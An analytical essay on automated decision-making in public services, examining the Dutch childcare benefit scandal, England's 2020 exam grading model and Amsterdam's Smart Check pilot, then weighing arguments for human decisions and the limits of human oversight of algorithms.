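The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications its officials should check by hand. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International later found that the officials who received these applications did not learn why the model had chosen each one.

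Officials then applied a rule that let them reclaim the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove that she had paid her own share of the childcare costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for a €300 payment might owe the full €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

Many parents knew the demands were wrong and appealed. They lost because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childcare agency, but the demands continued. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

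Over six years the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Its repayment demands put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020 as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

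Critics of automation often cite this scandal, and the model did direct a harsh rule at people with foreign backgrounds who did not know the model existed. But officials checked the files, investigators stopped the payments and judges dismissed the appeals. Picking cases at random would have spread the demands more evenly but made none of them fairer. Only a change to the rule could have made them fairer, and the officials handling the cases had no power to change it.

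### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed England's schools and the government cancelled the summer exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. It expected the estimates to be generous, so it used a statistical model to set most grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. For each subject, the model took a school's results from recent years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades to pupils in the order of the teachers' ranking.

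Suppose the model gives a chemistry class two As, eight Bs and ten Cs. The pupils ranked first and second get an A, and the third gets a B, however good she is. Her grade depends partly on the results of pupils who took the exam before her. In very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead, because past results are an unreliable guide for so few pupils. Private schools had more of these classes. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

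About 39% of the A-level grades that came out on 13 August were lower than the teachers' estimates. Only schools could appeal, on narrow grounds, and pupils could not challenge the ranking. But everybody knew that a model had set the grades, and many pupils could learn what their teachers had estimated. They all received their results on the same morning, so they could see that others were affected too. They protested, and on 17 August Ofqual announced that each pupil would receive the teachers' grade unless the model's was higher.

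England withdrew the model's results in four days, while the Dutch parents waited for years. England acted faster because the public understood the harm and because it fell on people all over the country at once. The appeals procedure contributed very little to that speed.

The human alternative also had drawbacks. The share of top grades rose from about 28% under the model to about 38%, compared with 25% the year before, and universities had to find room for applicants they had just rejected. Some teachers will have been more generous than others, and a pupil whose teacher underrated her had no exam result to prove it. Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate, because the exams never took place. The model did keep national results close to those of earlier years, which was Ofqual's main aim, but that did not help a pupil whose school had never had an A.

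### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The system was meant to screen welfare applications and select those that needed investigation. Caseworkers were making these selections, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer applications while catching a larger share of the faulty ones. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

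The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, limited it to 15 factors such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes how one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Even so, investigators could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, summon her to city hall or visit her home, and her payments might be late while they did so.

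City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wanted to know whether the system would help her. The council's comments led the city to use fewer factors and drop age, but after two more meetings the members still opposed it. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They also called it disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was too much emotion about the benefit system.

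The first tests supported the critics. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality and shows how much they depend on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
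| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, only a model that never flags anyone wrongly can make them equal on all four measures. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

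The city then adjusted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not. Western and non-Western applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, a side effect the city had not looked for. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

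The city had meanwhile tested its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. It was also now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

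The model's threshold was too low for ordinary use because more than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. With 800 people of each sex, that gap of 3.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

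De Koning wanted roughly another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but has not corrected. It has postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

### Whether people should decide until the harms are understood

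Roberts lists ten problems in arguing against AI in aid work, including decisions that nobody can explain and errors that nobody can correct. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. If a system may do widespread harm that the people it affects cannot detect, their complaints will not stop it, so humans should keep making the decisions until someone has found out what the harm is. This follows only if human mistakes are less harmful or easier to find, which Roberts does not show.

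Some opposition to automated decisions is simply dislike, which does not establish harm, since people can dislike a system that treats them well. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, describes a survey in which 41% of UK adults thought AI dangerous and unsuitable for the public sector. Digital Watch's *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches* reports that 70% of respondents in New South Wales were concerned about their government's use of AI. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* cites evidence that people see automated processes as potentially fairer than human ones, and some of Revealing Reality's jobseekers initially shared that view. Those who thought humans decided better often could not explain why.

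Amsterdam's Participation Council, however, gave a reason that anyone could check. If 3% of 1,000 applicants are fraudulent, a good screening tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 24 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones. Four in five people flagged for investigation will have committed no fraud, though some may have made mistakes worth correcting. The Council's argument is about harm, which de Koning's remark about emotion does not address.

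Delay is also harmful if the new system would have been better. Amsterdam learned that its predictions were wrong only by running the pilot. Had they been right, every year of waiting would have left up to 125 more people facing debt collection. An agency therefore usually doesn't know how much harm waiting will do when it has to decide, and it won't find out from an open-ended delay. Roberts would wait until all ten problems on his list are gone, which is in practice a ban. An agency that defers a system should say in advance which test would end the wait and when it will run that test.

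The hardest objection to answer is that people can discriminate without anyone noticing. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building an automated system to replace them. In Germany, researchers sent out matched applications and found that a would-be car mechanic with a Turkish name needed about 50% more applications to get an interview, which no single rejection letter would have revealed. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and Amsterdam had no good answer. Van der Vliet replied that her group had always called the existing process discriminatory too.

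Ignorance about a new system is a good reason not to give it power over thousands of people at once, because one faulty rule could harm all of them. But the existing process may also be unsafe. Amsterdam's caseworkers would have failed the same bias test that Smart Check failed, and if they had been required to pass it, the city would have needed a plan to improve both.

### Notice, consultation and small trials

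Institutions can reduce the public's ignorance while they wait, and most people would welcome it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 76% said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. A refusal letter that explains the system's part in the decision, the facts it relied on and how to ask for a review would help much more than a line in a privacy policy. In the earlier example, suppose such a letter raised the share who recognise the error to 80%, the share who know about review to 90% and the share who apply to 50%. The agency would then correct 108 of its 400 errors instead of 36, leaving 73% uncorrected.

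Consultation can find problems before anyone receives a decision, but only if the institution is willing to act on the answers. Ofqual received more than 12,000 responses when it consulted on its plans in 2020, but did not publish the full details of its model until results day. Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect and went ahead despite their objections.

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a framework for humanitarian agencies, is meant to close this gap. It advises agencies to talk to communities about the problem before proposing AI as the solution, to pay people for taking part and to accept a refusal as a legitimate outcome. The agency and the community should agree on things the system must never do. Before the system goes live, the agency should tell people what the system does, how to challenge its decisions and who is accountable, through channels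 they already use. After that, the community can require the agency to pause or stop the system at set review points. *SAFE AI* uses the term "participation washing" for consulting people who have no real power over the decision, and the term fairly describes the Participation Council's position by March 2022.

The framework is voluntary and dates only from May 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. It also leaves open who should have the power to stop a system. Benefit recipients know best what an investigation is like, but taxpayers have an interest in preventing fraud, and future claimants may not share the views of present ones. Amsterdam's elected city council might have weighed these interests, but it heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. A power to pause a system until the agency has answered a specific objection is easier to defend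 than a permanent veto. Such a power would have required the city to answer the objection about the 3%.

McElhinney and colleagues also recommend starting with a small pilot. Amsterdam's pilot exposed a bad system after 1,600 applications instead of after several years. However, a trial of that size provides much less information about small groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the pilot included about 32 of its members. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. To learn more, the city would have to run a longer trial or check extra cases from that group, and it would first have to know which group to look at. Members of the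 group are the people most likely to tell the city, if they know that the system exists.

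## Arguments for a human decision even when the machine is accurate

Suppose Amsterdam's Smart Check had worked. Its records were correct, the connection never failed, applicants knew what the system did, and it made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers for every group anyone had thought to test. If a woman it flagged for investigation asked for a person to decide instead, her request would fail under the cost rule, because a caseworker would cost more and be more likely to get it wrong. Any claim she still had would have to rest on something other than accuracy.

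The scope of the argument for a human decision depends on what is being decided. Good test cases are a parking fine, a prison sentence and the allocation of a donated liver in the middle of the night, assuming in each case that the machine makes fewer errors than the person who would replace it.

### Decisions without a right answer

A machine can make fewer errors than a person only when the question has a right answer. A parking fine has one, since the car either overstayed or it didn't. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, point out that a defendant's guilt can also have a correct answer, but that the length of a sentence may not. The length depends on what punishment is for, so two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about the sentence, and nothing that happens later will show which was right.

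A court that sentences by predicted risk ignores what defendants deserve, even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose one defendant committed a serious assault and has a 10% chance of reoffending, while another stole a bicycle for the fourth time and has a 60% chance. The court would give the thief the longer sentence. Solove and Matsumi argue that automation generally pushes decisions in this direction because factors that are easy to measure crowd out those that aren't. They add that the predictions are also unstable, since reoffending depends partly on what happens in prison and on release, and therefore on the sentence itself.

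One reply is that automating a decision at least requires people to state their goal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites research on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent and rarely explained why. To automate the ranking, they would have had to choose an explicit goal.

People have to make the value judgements, but they might be able to make them once, when writing the rule, instead of in every case. That seems doubtful for sentencing, because the facts that make an offence more or less serious are too varied to list and weigh in advance. Solove and Matsumi make a similar point about college admissions, where selectors want consistent standards, some exceptions and a balanced class all at once. They don't show that selectors are good at meeting all three aims.

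### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, offer the most careful version of the demand for individual consideration. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any rule learned from past cases will be wrong for some people, and nobody can tell in advance who they are. (Anyone who could would simply correct the rule.)
2. A decision-maker should not seriously harm someone without taking care to rule out that she is one of them.
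3. A good average record is not enough care, because an average may not hold for her.
4. The decision-maker must therefore check whether the rule suits her, and check harder when more harm is at stake.

This right concerns how a decision is made, not whether it is correct. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong all of them, even those who happened to receive a suitable sentence. A careful decision need not violate the right, even if it turns out badly.

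The check has to cover both how much the decision-maker knows about the person and how much uncertainty remains. More facts do not always help. In one of Cen and Raghavan's examples, a medical system compares each patient with similar past patients. Matching them on weight at every age, as well as present weight, makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer patients to compare. Some uncertainty will remain however much anyone knows. In their extreme example, nobody could know enough about a newborn to justify confining him for life in case he one day commits murder.

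None of the four steps requires a human. Cen and Raghavan apply the duty to machines as well as to the people who use them, and a program that refused to harm anyone when it was unsure might satisfy it. The argument supports a human decision only with the added premise that only a person can notice what is unusual about a case. Cen and Raghavan observe that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, whereas a judge who learns that a defendant has dependants can take that into account. This point is weaker now than it was in 2022 because a language model can read a letter about the defendant's children, but how much weight the letter deserves is again a question of values.

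It is also hard to say what treating someone as an individual means. In an example from *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a skilled driver with a red sports car resents paying for other people's accidents. His insurer could fit a device that records how he drives, but it would still have to compare his recordings with those of other drivers. A human underwriter who interviewed him would be comparing him with drivers she had met. People who ask for individual treatment are therefore asking the decision-maker to consider more of the relevant facts, where the cost of getting them is reasonable. Their case is strongest when they would gladly supply a fact but the system has no way to accept it.

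### Reasons and accountability

An institution with power over people owes them reasons for its decisions, partly so that they can contest its mistakes and partly out of respect for what they stand to lose. Someone should also answer for the decision, and software tends to obscure who that is. On this argument, a person should decide because a person can give reasons and take responsibility.

The usual objection is that people cannot reliably explain their own thinking either. In response, *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg's argument that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. This answers the objection well, but it weakens the case for a human decision. If written reasons, records and appeals can keep inscrutable officials in check, an agency could apply the same requirements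 to its software.

Accuracy alone does not meet those requirements. The same chapter imagines a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The only supplier sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, so the coach ends up with a fast team. A quick runner with small feet has no reason to accept her rejection, even though the method works well on average. Having a human decide instead of a computer would help her only if that person timed her rather than looking at her shoes.

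Having a human decision-maker does not guarantee that a person can learn the reasons for a decision. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method Loomis could not examine because it was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because it held that he could have denied or explained the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden of proof on him. Learning which facts had raised his score and how often people with that score reoffend would have helped him more than having a human judge did.

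Accountability requires a named person who answers for the system, has the authority to change it, and faces consequences if it goes wrong. That person does not have to decide individual cases.

### Judges who can be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement by the same process. A juror knows that she may one day be a defendant, so she can imagine herself in the defendant's place, and the verdict becomes an act of self-government. A program cannot be put on trial, and no improvement in software could meet this requirement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots also stand trial.

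*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For instance, if one end is to discourage cruel punishments, legislators approving a sentencing program that would also apply to them have much the same motive as jurors to avoid them.

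Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. This is plausible, because if a legislature programs in a shorter sentence for defendants whose parents are dying, a defendant who qualifies is entitled to it, so giving it to him is not an act of mercy.

But mercy only reduces punishment, so a court could leave room for it by letting a program set the sentence and a person shorten it. Discretion to be lenient can also widen racial disparities, as it did among Kentucky's judges. And the reversal of roles is often theoretical. The law could send a judge to prison for burglary, but she is unlikely to worry about it. The argument therefore suits juries better than judges, and is weaker still for a benefits official who never expects to claim benefits.

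### Dignity

Langford, in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, describes the human rights reaction to automated public decisions as mixed but negative on balance. He reports dangers of new forms of social control, arbitrariness and inequality. Some of these depend on the system being bad, so they count less against one that is accurate and well understood. An appeal to dignity does not depend on error, because even a correct decision could violate a person's dignity.

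Cen and Raghavan distinguish two meanings of dignity. Inherent dignity, an idea they trace to Kant, is a worth that every human being has and that nobody can exchange or lose. In practice it mostly protects people from interference. Dignity as recognition requires society to respect each person as a particular individual. This second meaning can support a human decision if only another person can give that recognition. On this view, a program can record that a woman nursed her mother for six years, but she is not recognized until a person considers what she did.

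The argument from dignity is hard to refute but also hard to apply. Cen and Raghavan themselves consider dignity too abstract to use without a more specific right, since lawyers invoke it in conflicting ways. A human decision may not protect dignity either. An official who stamps forty files an hour does not recognise applicants as individuals, and some applicants would find it more humiliating to explain their debts to a stranger in person than to fill in a form.

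The official who listens to the woman needs the power to change the decision, but he does not have to make the original one. A formula could produce the first result, and the official could explain it to her and review it in light of what she said. If nothing she said could alter the outcome, she would be right to call the conversation a charade.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

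In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines most of these grounds and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He argues that an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" is usually better protection, and that it would also cover concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that 20% of the people with a predicted 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend.

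In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Some residents presumably kept bad pipes as a result. Huq also takes seriously the best anecdote for human decisions, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official found the mistake. The problem was bad data, so a right to an accurate machine decision would have covered her too.

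Human decisions often lack the virtues that people claim for them. In one US Social Security office, the busiest judges' approval rates for disability claims ranged from under 10% to over 90%, so a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge decided her case. The bail hearings that Angelova and colleagues studied were rushed. A judge bound by a mandatory minimum sentence is no more able than a program to make allowances for the individual.

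Even appeals to a person can do harm. Huq's short Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents object to their children's deservedly low grades and persuade fallible officials to raise them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program grades 1,000 pupils and gets 40 grades wrong. Of the 200 pupils who appeal, 10 have a grade that is too low and 190 have the right one. If reviewers correct 8 of the 10 and wrongly raise 19 of the 190, the number of wrong grades rises from 40 to 51. At those rates, appeals reduce the number of errors only if more than one in nine appellants has a grade that is too low. Appeals could still be worthwhile here if a grade that is too low does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one that is too high.

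Huq's alternative also has weaknesses. Calibration alone is a low standard. If 20% of all defendants reoffend, a system that gives every defendant a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between them. A useful right would also have to require relevant facts about the individual, as Cen and Raghavan ask. One person would find the right difficult to enforce. A claimant can often find out whether a human decided her case, but to show that a score is badly calibrated she needs the outcomes of thousands of other people. The essay in Psyche accepts that review has to examine the tool's overall performance, so most of the work would fall to regulators or to people suing as a group.

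Huq also limits machine decisions to those that officials make in large numbers and for which there are enough past data, such as welfare and hiring decisions and the predictions used in bail and sentencing. He excludes much of what courts now settle at trial. Solove and Matsumi quote him as saying that machine decisions are "not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components". He and they disagree less about how long a sentence should be than the titles of their articles suggest.

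### A parking fine, a prison sentence and a liver

The arguments support different kinds of human involvement, and the same argument can support more in one decision than in another.

| Argument | Parking fine | Prison sentence | Emergency organ allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on values | People set the rule in advance | Human decision | People set the criteria in advance |
| Individual consideration | Human review on request | Human review before the sentence begins | Human review of the facts before surgery |
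| Reasons and accountability | Better reasons | Better reasons | Better reasons, given afterwards |
| Role reversal and mercy | No human decision in each case | Human decision, or at least a power to reduce the sentence | No human decision in each case |
| Dignity | Better reasons | Human review with a hearing | A person to explain the result |

For a parking fine, a photograph with the time and the rule beside it gives the driver nearly all the reasons she needs. The councillors who made the rule can be fined under it too, which is about as much role reversal as a parking fine requires. But no list of valid excuses can be complete, so a driver who stopped because her passenger was having a stroke should be able to reach a person. If a city issues 100,000 fines a year, having an official spend five minutes on each would take about 8,300 hours, while spending twenty minutes on each of 3,000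 contested fines would take 1,000. Review on request is enough, at least until unpaid fines mount up and the city proposes to seize someone's car.

Prison sentencing calls for a human decision mainly because somebody has to weigh the gravity of the offence, the offender's circumstances and the safety of others, and no legislature can fix all those weights beforehand. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of capital punishment in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), when it struck down mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record. Cen and Raghavan note that many juries had refused to convict murderers rather than subject them to an automatic death sentence.

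A judge should therefore decide the sentence and explain it. She can still leave the prediction of reoffending to a machine, given how poorly judges predicted misconduct in the bail studies. Keeping this discretion means accepting some inconsistency. Two people who did the same thing will sometimes get three years and five years because they had different judges. Guidelines can narrow that gap, but closing it would remove the judgement that was the reason for having a judge.

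Allocating a liver raises questions of value at least as hard as those in sentencing. Suppose one patient would gain ten years of life from a transplant but can safely wait six months, while another would gain four years but will die this week without it. Predictions cannot determine who should have the liver, but a hearing long enough to be fair might leave it unusable. This urgency is a reason to settle the criteria publicly and in advance, so that surgeons don't have to invent them during an emergency.

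A doctor who moves one patient up the list out of mercy also moves another down, perhaps fatally, whereas a judge can shorten a sentence without taking anything from another prisoner. Cen and Raghavan's own procedure for contesting a decision would let the institution reply that an exception would do disproportionate harm to other people. A machine can therefore apply the ranking, but patients should be able to correct their records while they wait, a clinician should confirm on the night that the patient is fit for surgery, and someone should afterwards explain the result to those who were passed over.

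### If people preferred the machine

Most of these arguments assume that people want a human to decide. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use artificial intelligence instead. A defendant who believes that local judges are harsher on people of his race might well prefer a formula.

If the right to be an exception belongs to the individual, its defenders should let her waive it. Those who argue from dignity have a harder choice, because Kant tied dignity to a person's power to decide for herself, which makes it awkward to overrule her for the sake of her dignity. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) propose fixed limits on high-stakes automation that "nominal consent" cannot lift. Consent could be called nominal if a claimant chose a machine's answer today over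 a caseworker's in seven months, since that choice doesn't show that she prefers machines. But if both answers would take a week and she still chose the machine, Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues would have to explain why her consent was only nominal.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that a defendant cannot waive role reversal, because it concerns how citizens govern one another. They would then have to deny a defendant the more accurate decision he wants, for the good of democracy. Solove and Matsumi could fairly argue that popularity does not make a sentence just. But if voters debated the aims of punishment and chose to have a program apply their conclusions, people would have made the value judgement. The remaining objection would be that the program's rules could not cover every case.

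Huq's side would also have to concede that if people may have a machine because they prefer one, Flint's residents were entitled to prefer human decisions, even if that left bad pipes in the ground. A defender of the well-calibrated machine can avoid this concession by arguing from performance alone, but then cannot count a public majority in favour of machines as an argument.

Letting each person choose between a human and an automated decision would work for a parking fine, where the choice affects hardly anyone else. It could not work for allocating a donated liver, because two patients who chose different methods might both be ranked first. For a prison sentence, the defendant would have to choose before learning either result. If he could see both, he would take the shorter sentence, and sentences would fall regardless of which method was better.

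## Whether the human reviewer really decides

A claimant who asks for human review often gets a reviewer who sees the automated result and can change it. If the reviewer approves every result, the claimant has waited longer for the same answer. A reviewer who changes results on a hunch may overturn a correct decision. The review helps the claimant only if the reviewer changes results mainly when they are wrong.

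### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission if he stops a benefit because the software flagged the claimant, even though a payslip in the file contradicts the flag. He makes an error of omission if he misses an underpayment because the software raised no alert. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts the usual explanation, from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, that such errors come from how people ration their attention. Rationing it is often sensible. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every file will rarely find an error and will take longer than colleagues who check fewer.

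Wrong automated suggestions can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, since the product was simulated.

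People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice after seeing one error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had watched a formula make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A benefits reviewer who catches the software in an absurd mistake may distrust it for the rest of the day, although nearly all its other results are right.

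Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found both tendencies in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. They earned more if the applicant they picked performed well. Some decided alone, while others received advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

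The researchers warned participants using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed it as often as others followed the fair model, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

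### What a reviewer needs to correct a mistake

Suppose the software refuses a woman's claim because it counted wages from a job she left in March. Like the call workers in Allegheny County, the reviewer needs a source of facts besides the faulty wage record, such as a call to her or her former employer. The check also has to be easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify independently.

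An explanation of the output is a poor substitute for independent information. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations can still be useful. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that a decision-maker who cannot see the reasons for a prediction cannot know how much weight to give it, and Walter (2023), in a policy brief, describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants to recognise the bias. The two experimental results are compatible, because an explanation can reveal that a system counts something it should ignore, such as nationality, but cannot reveal that the woman left her job in March.

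Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether a measurement in tissue samples was above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

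Reviewers also need skill, which fades without use. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites older research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's abilities. If software decides all the straightforward claims, an office will eventually employ reviewers who have never decided one. Reviewers could stay in practice by deciding a few claims a week from scratch.

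Reviewers may have formal authority to override a decision but still be discouraged from using it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. If agreeing takes one click, a reviewer with forty files left has a strong reason to agree. Asking for a sentence of reasons either way would remove part of the difference in effort. Loyalty to an employer also matters. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they wanted better guidance on when to override.

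*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. The register stresses that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept a result that they and their managers regard as objective. This risk is an inference from the register and earlier research, and the paper does not show how Avola's users behave.

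In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) advise benefits agencies to create dedicated review jobs and give reviewers enough time and support to overturn the system's decisions. They admit that nobody yet knows what training works. They also state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but they support this by citing Green, who argues the opposite.

### Green's criticism

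Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people usually cannot do what any of these policies require.

An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy with an official who approves the results without checking them. The second kind lets officials override the system, but the bail studies showed that most of them do this badly. The third requires officials to understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else in the file, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. In all three cases, agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which Green considers harder than making the prediction oneself.

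Green's second criticism is that these policies make faulty systems acceptable. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about the accuracy of risk scores but allowed judges to use them because they kept their discretion. It upheld his sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

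Oversight also shifts blame to the people with the least control. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but their chief and his suppliers had chosen to give them that system.

### Making the agency prove that its oversight works

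Green would require an agency to justify the whole arrangement in writing before using it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. He believes some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate the software is, so the agency would first have to show that its use is not one of them. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

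If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may advise them only if tests show that its advice improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, everyone should assume that an agency's human oversight does not work unless the agency proves otherwise. The agency would test how well people work with the software in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and would keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance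 technology since 2018.

One reply to Green is that his evidence mostly concerns people second-guessing a prediction, often from the same file. He thinks reviews that a claimant requests after the decision are also unlikely to produce better results in most settings. Michigan's unemployment appeals count against this, because the hearings often brought out new facts. His stronger objections are that such reviews come late and that many people will never ask for one.

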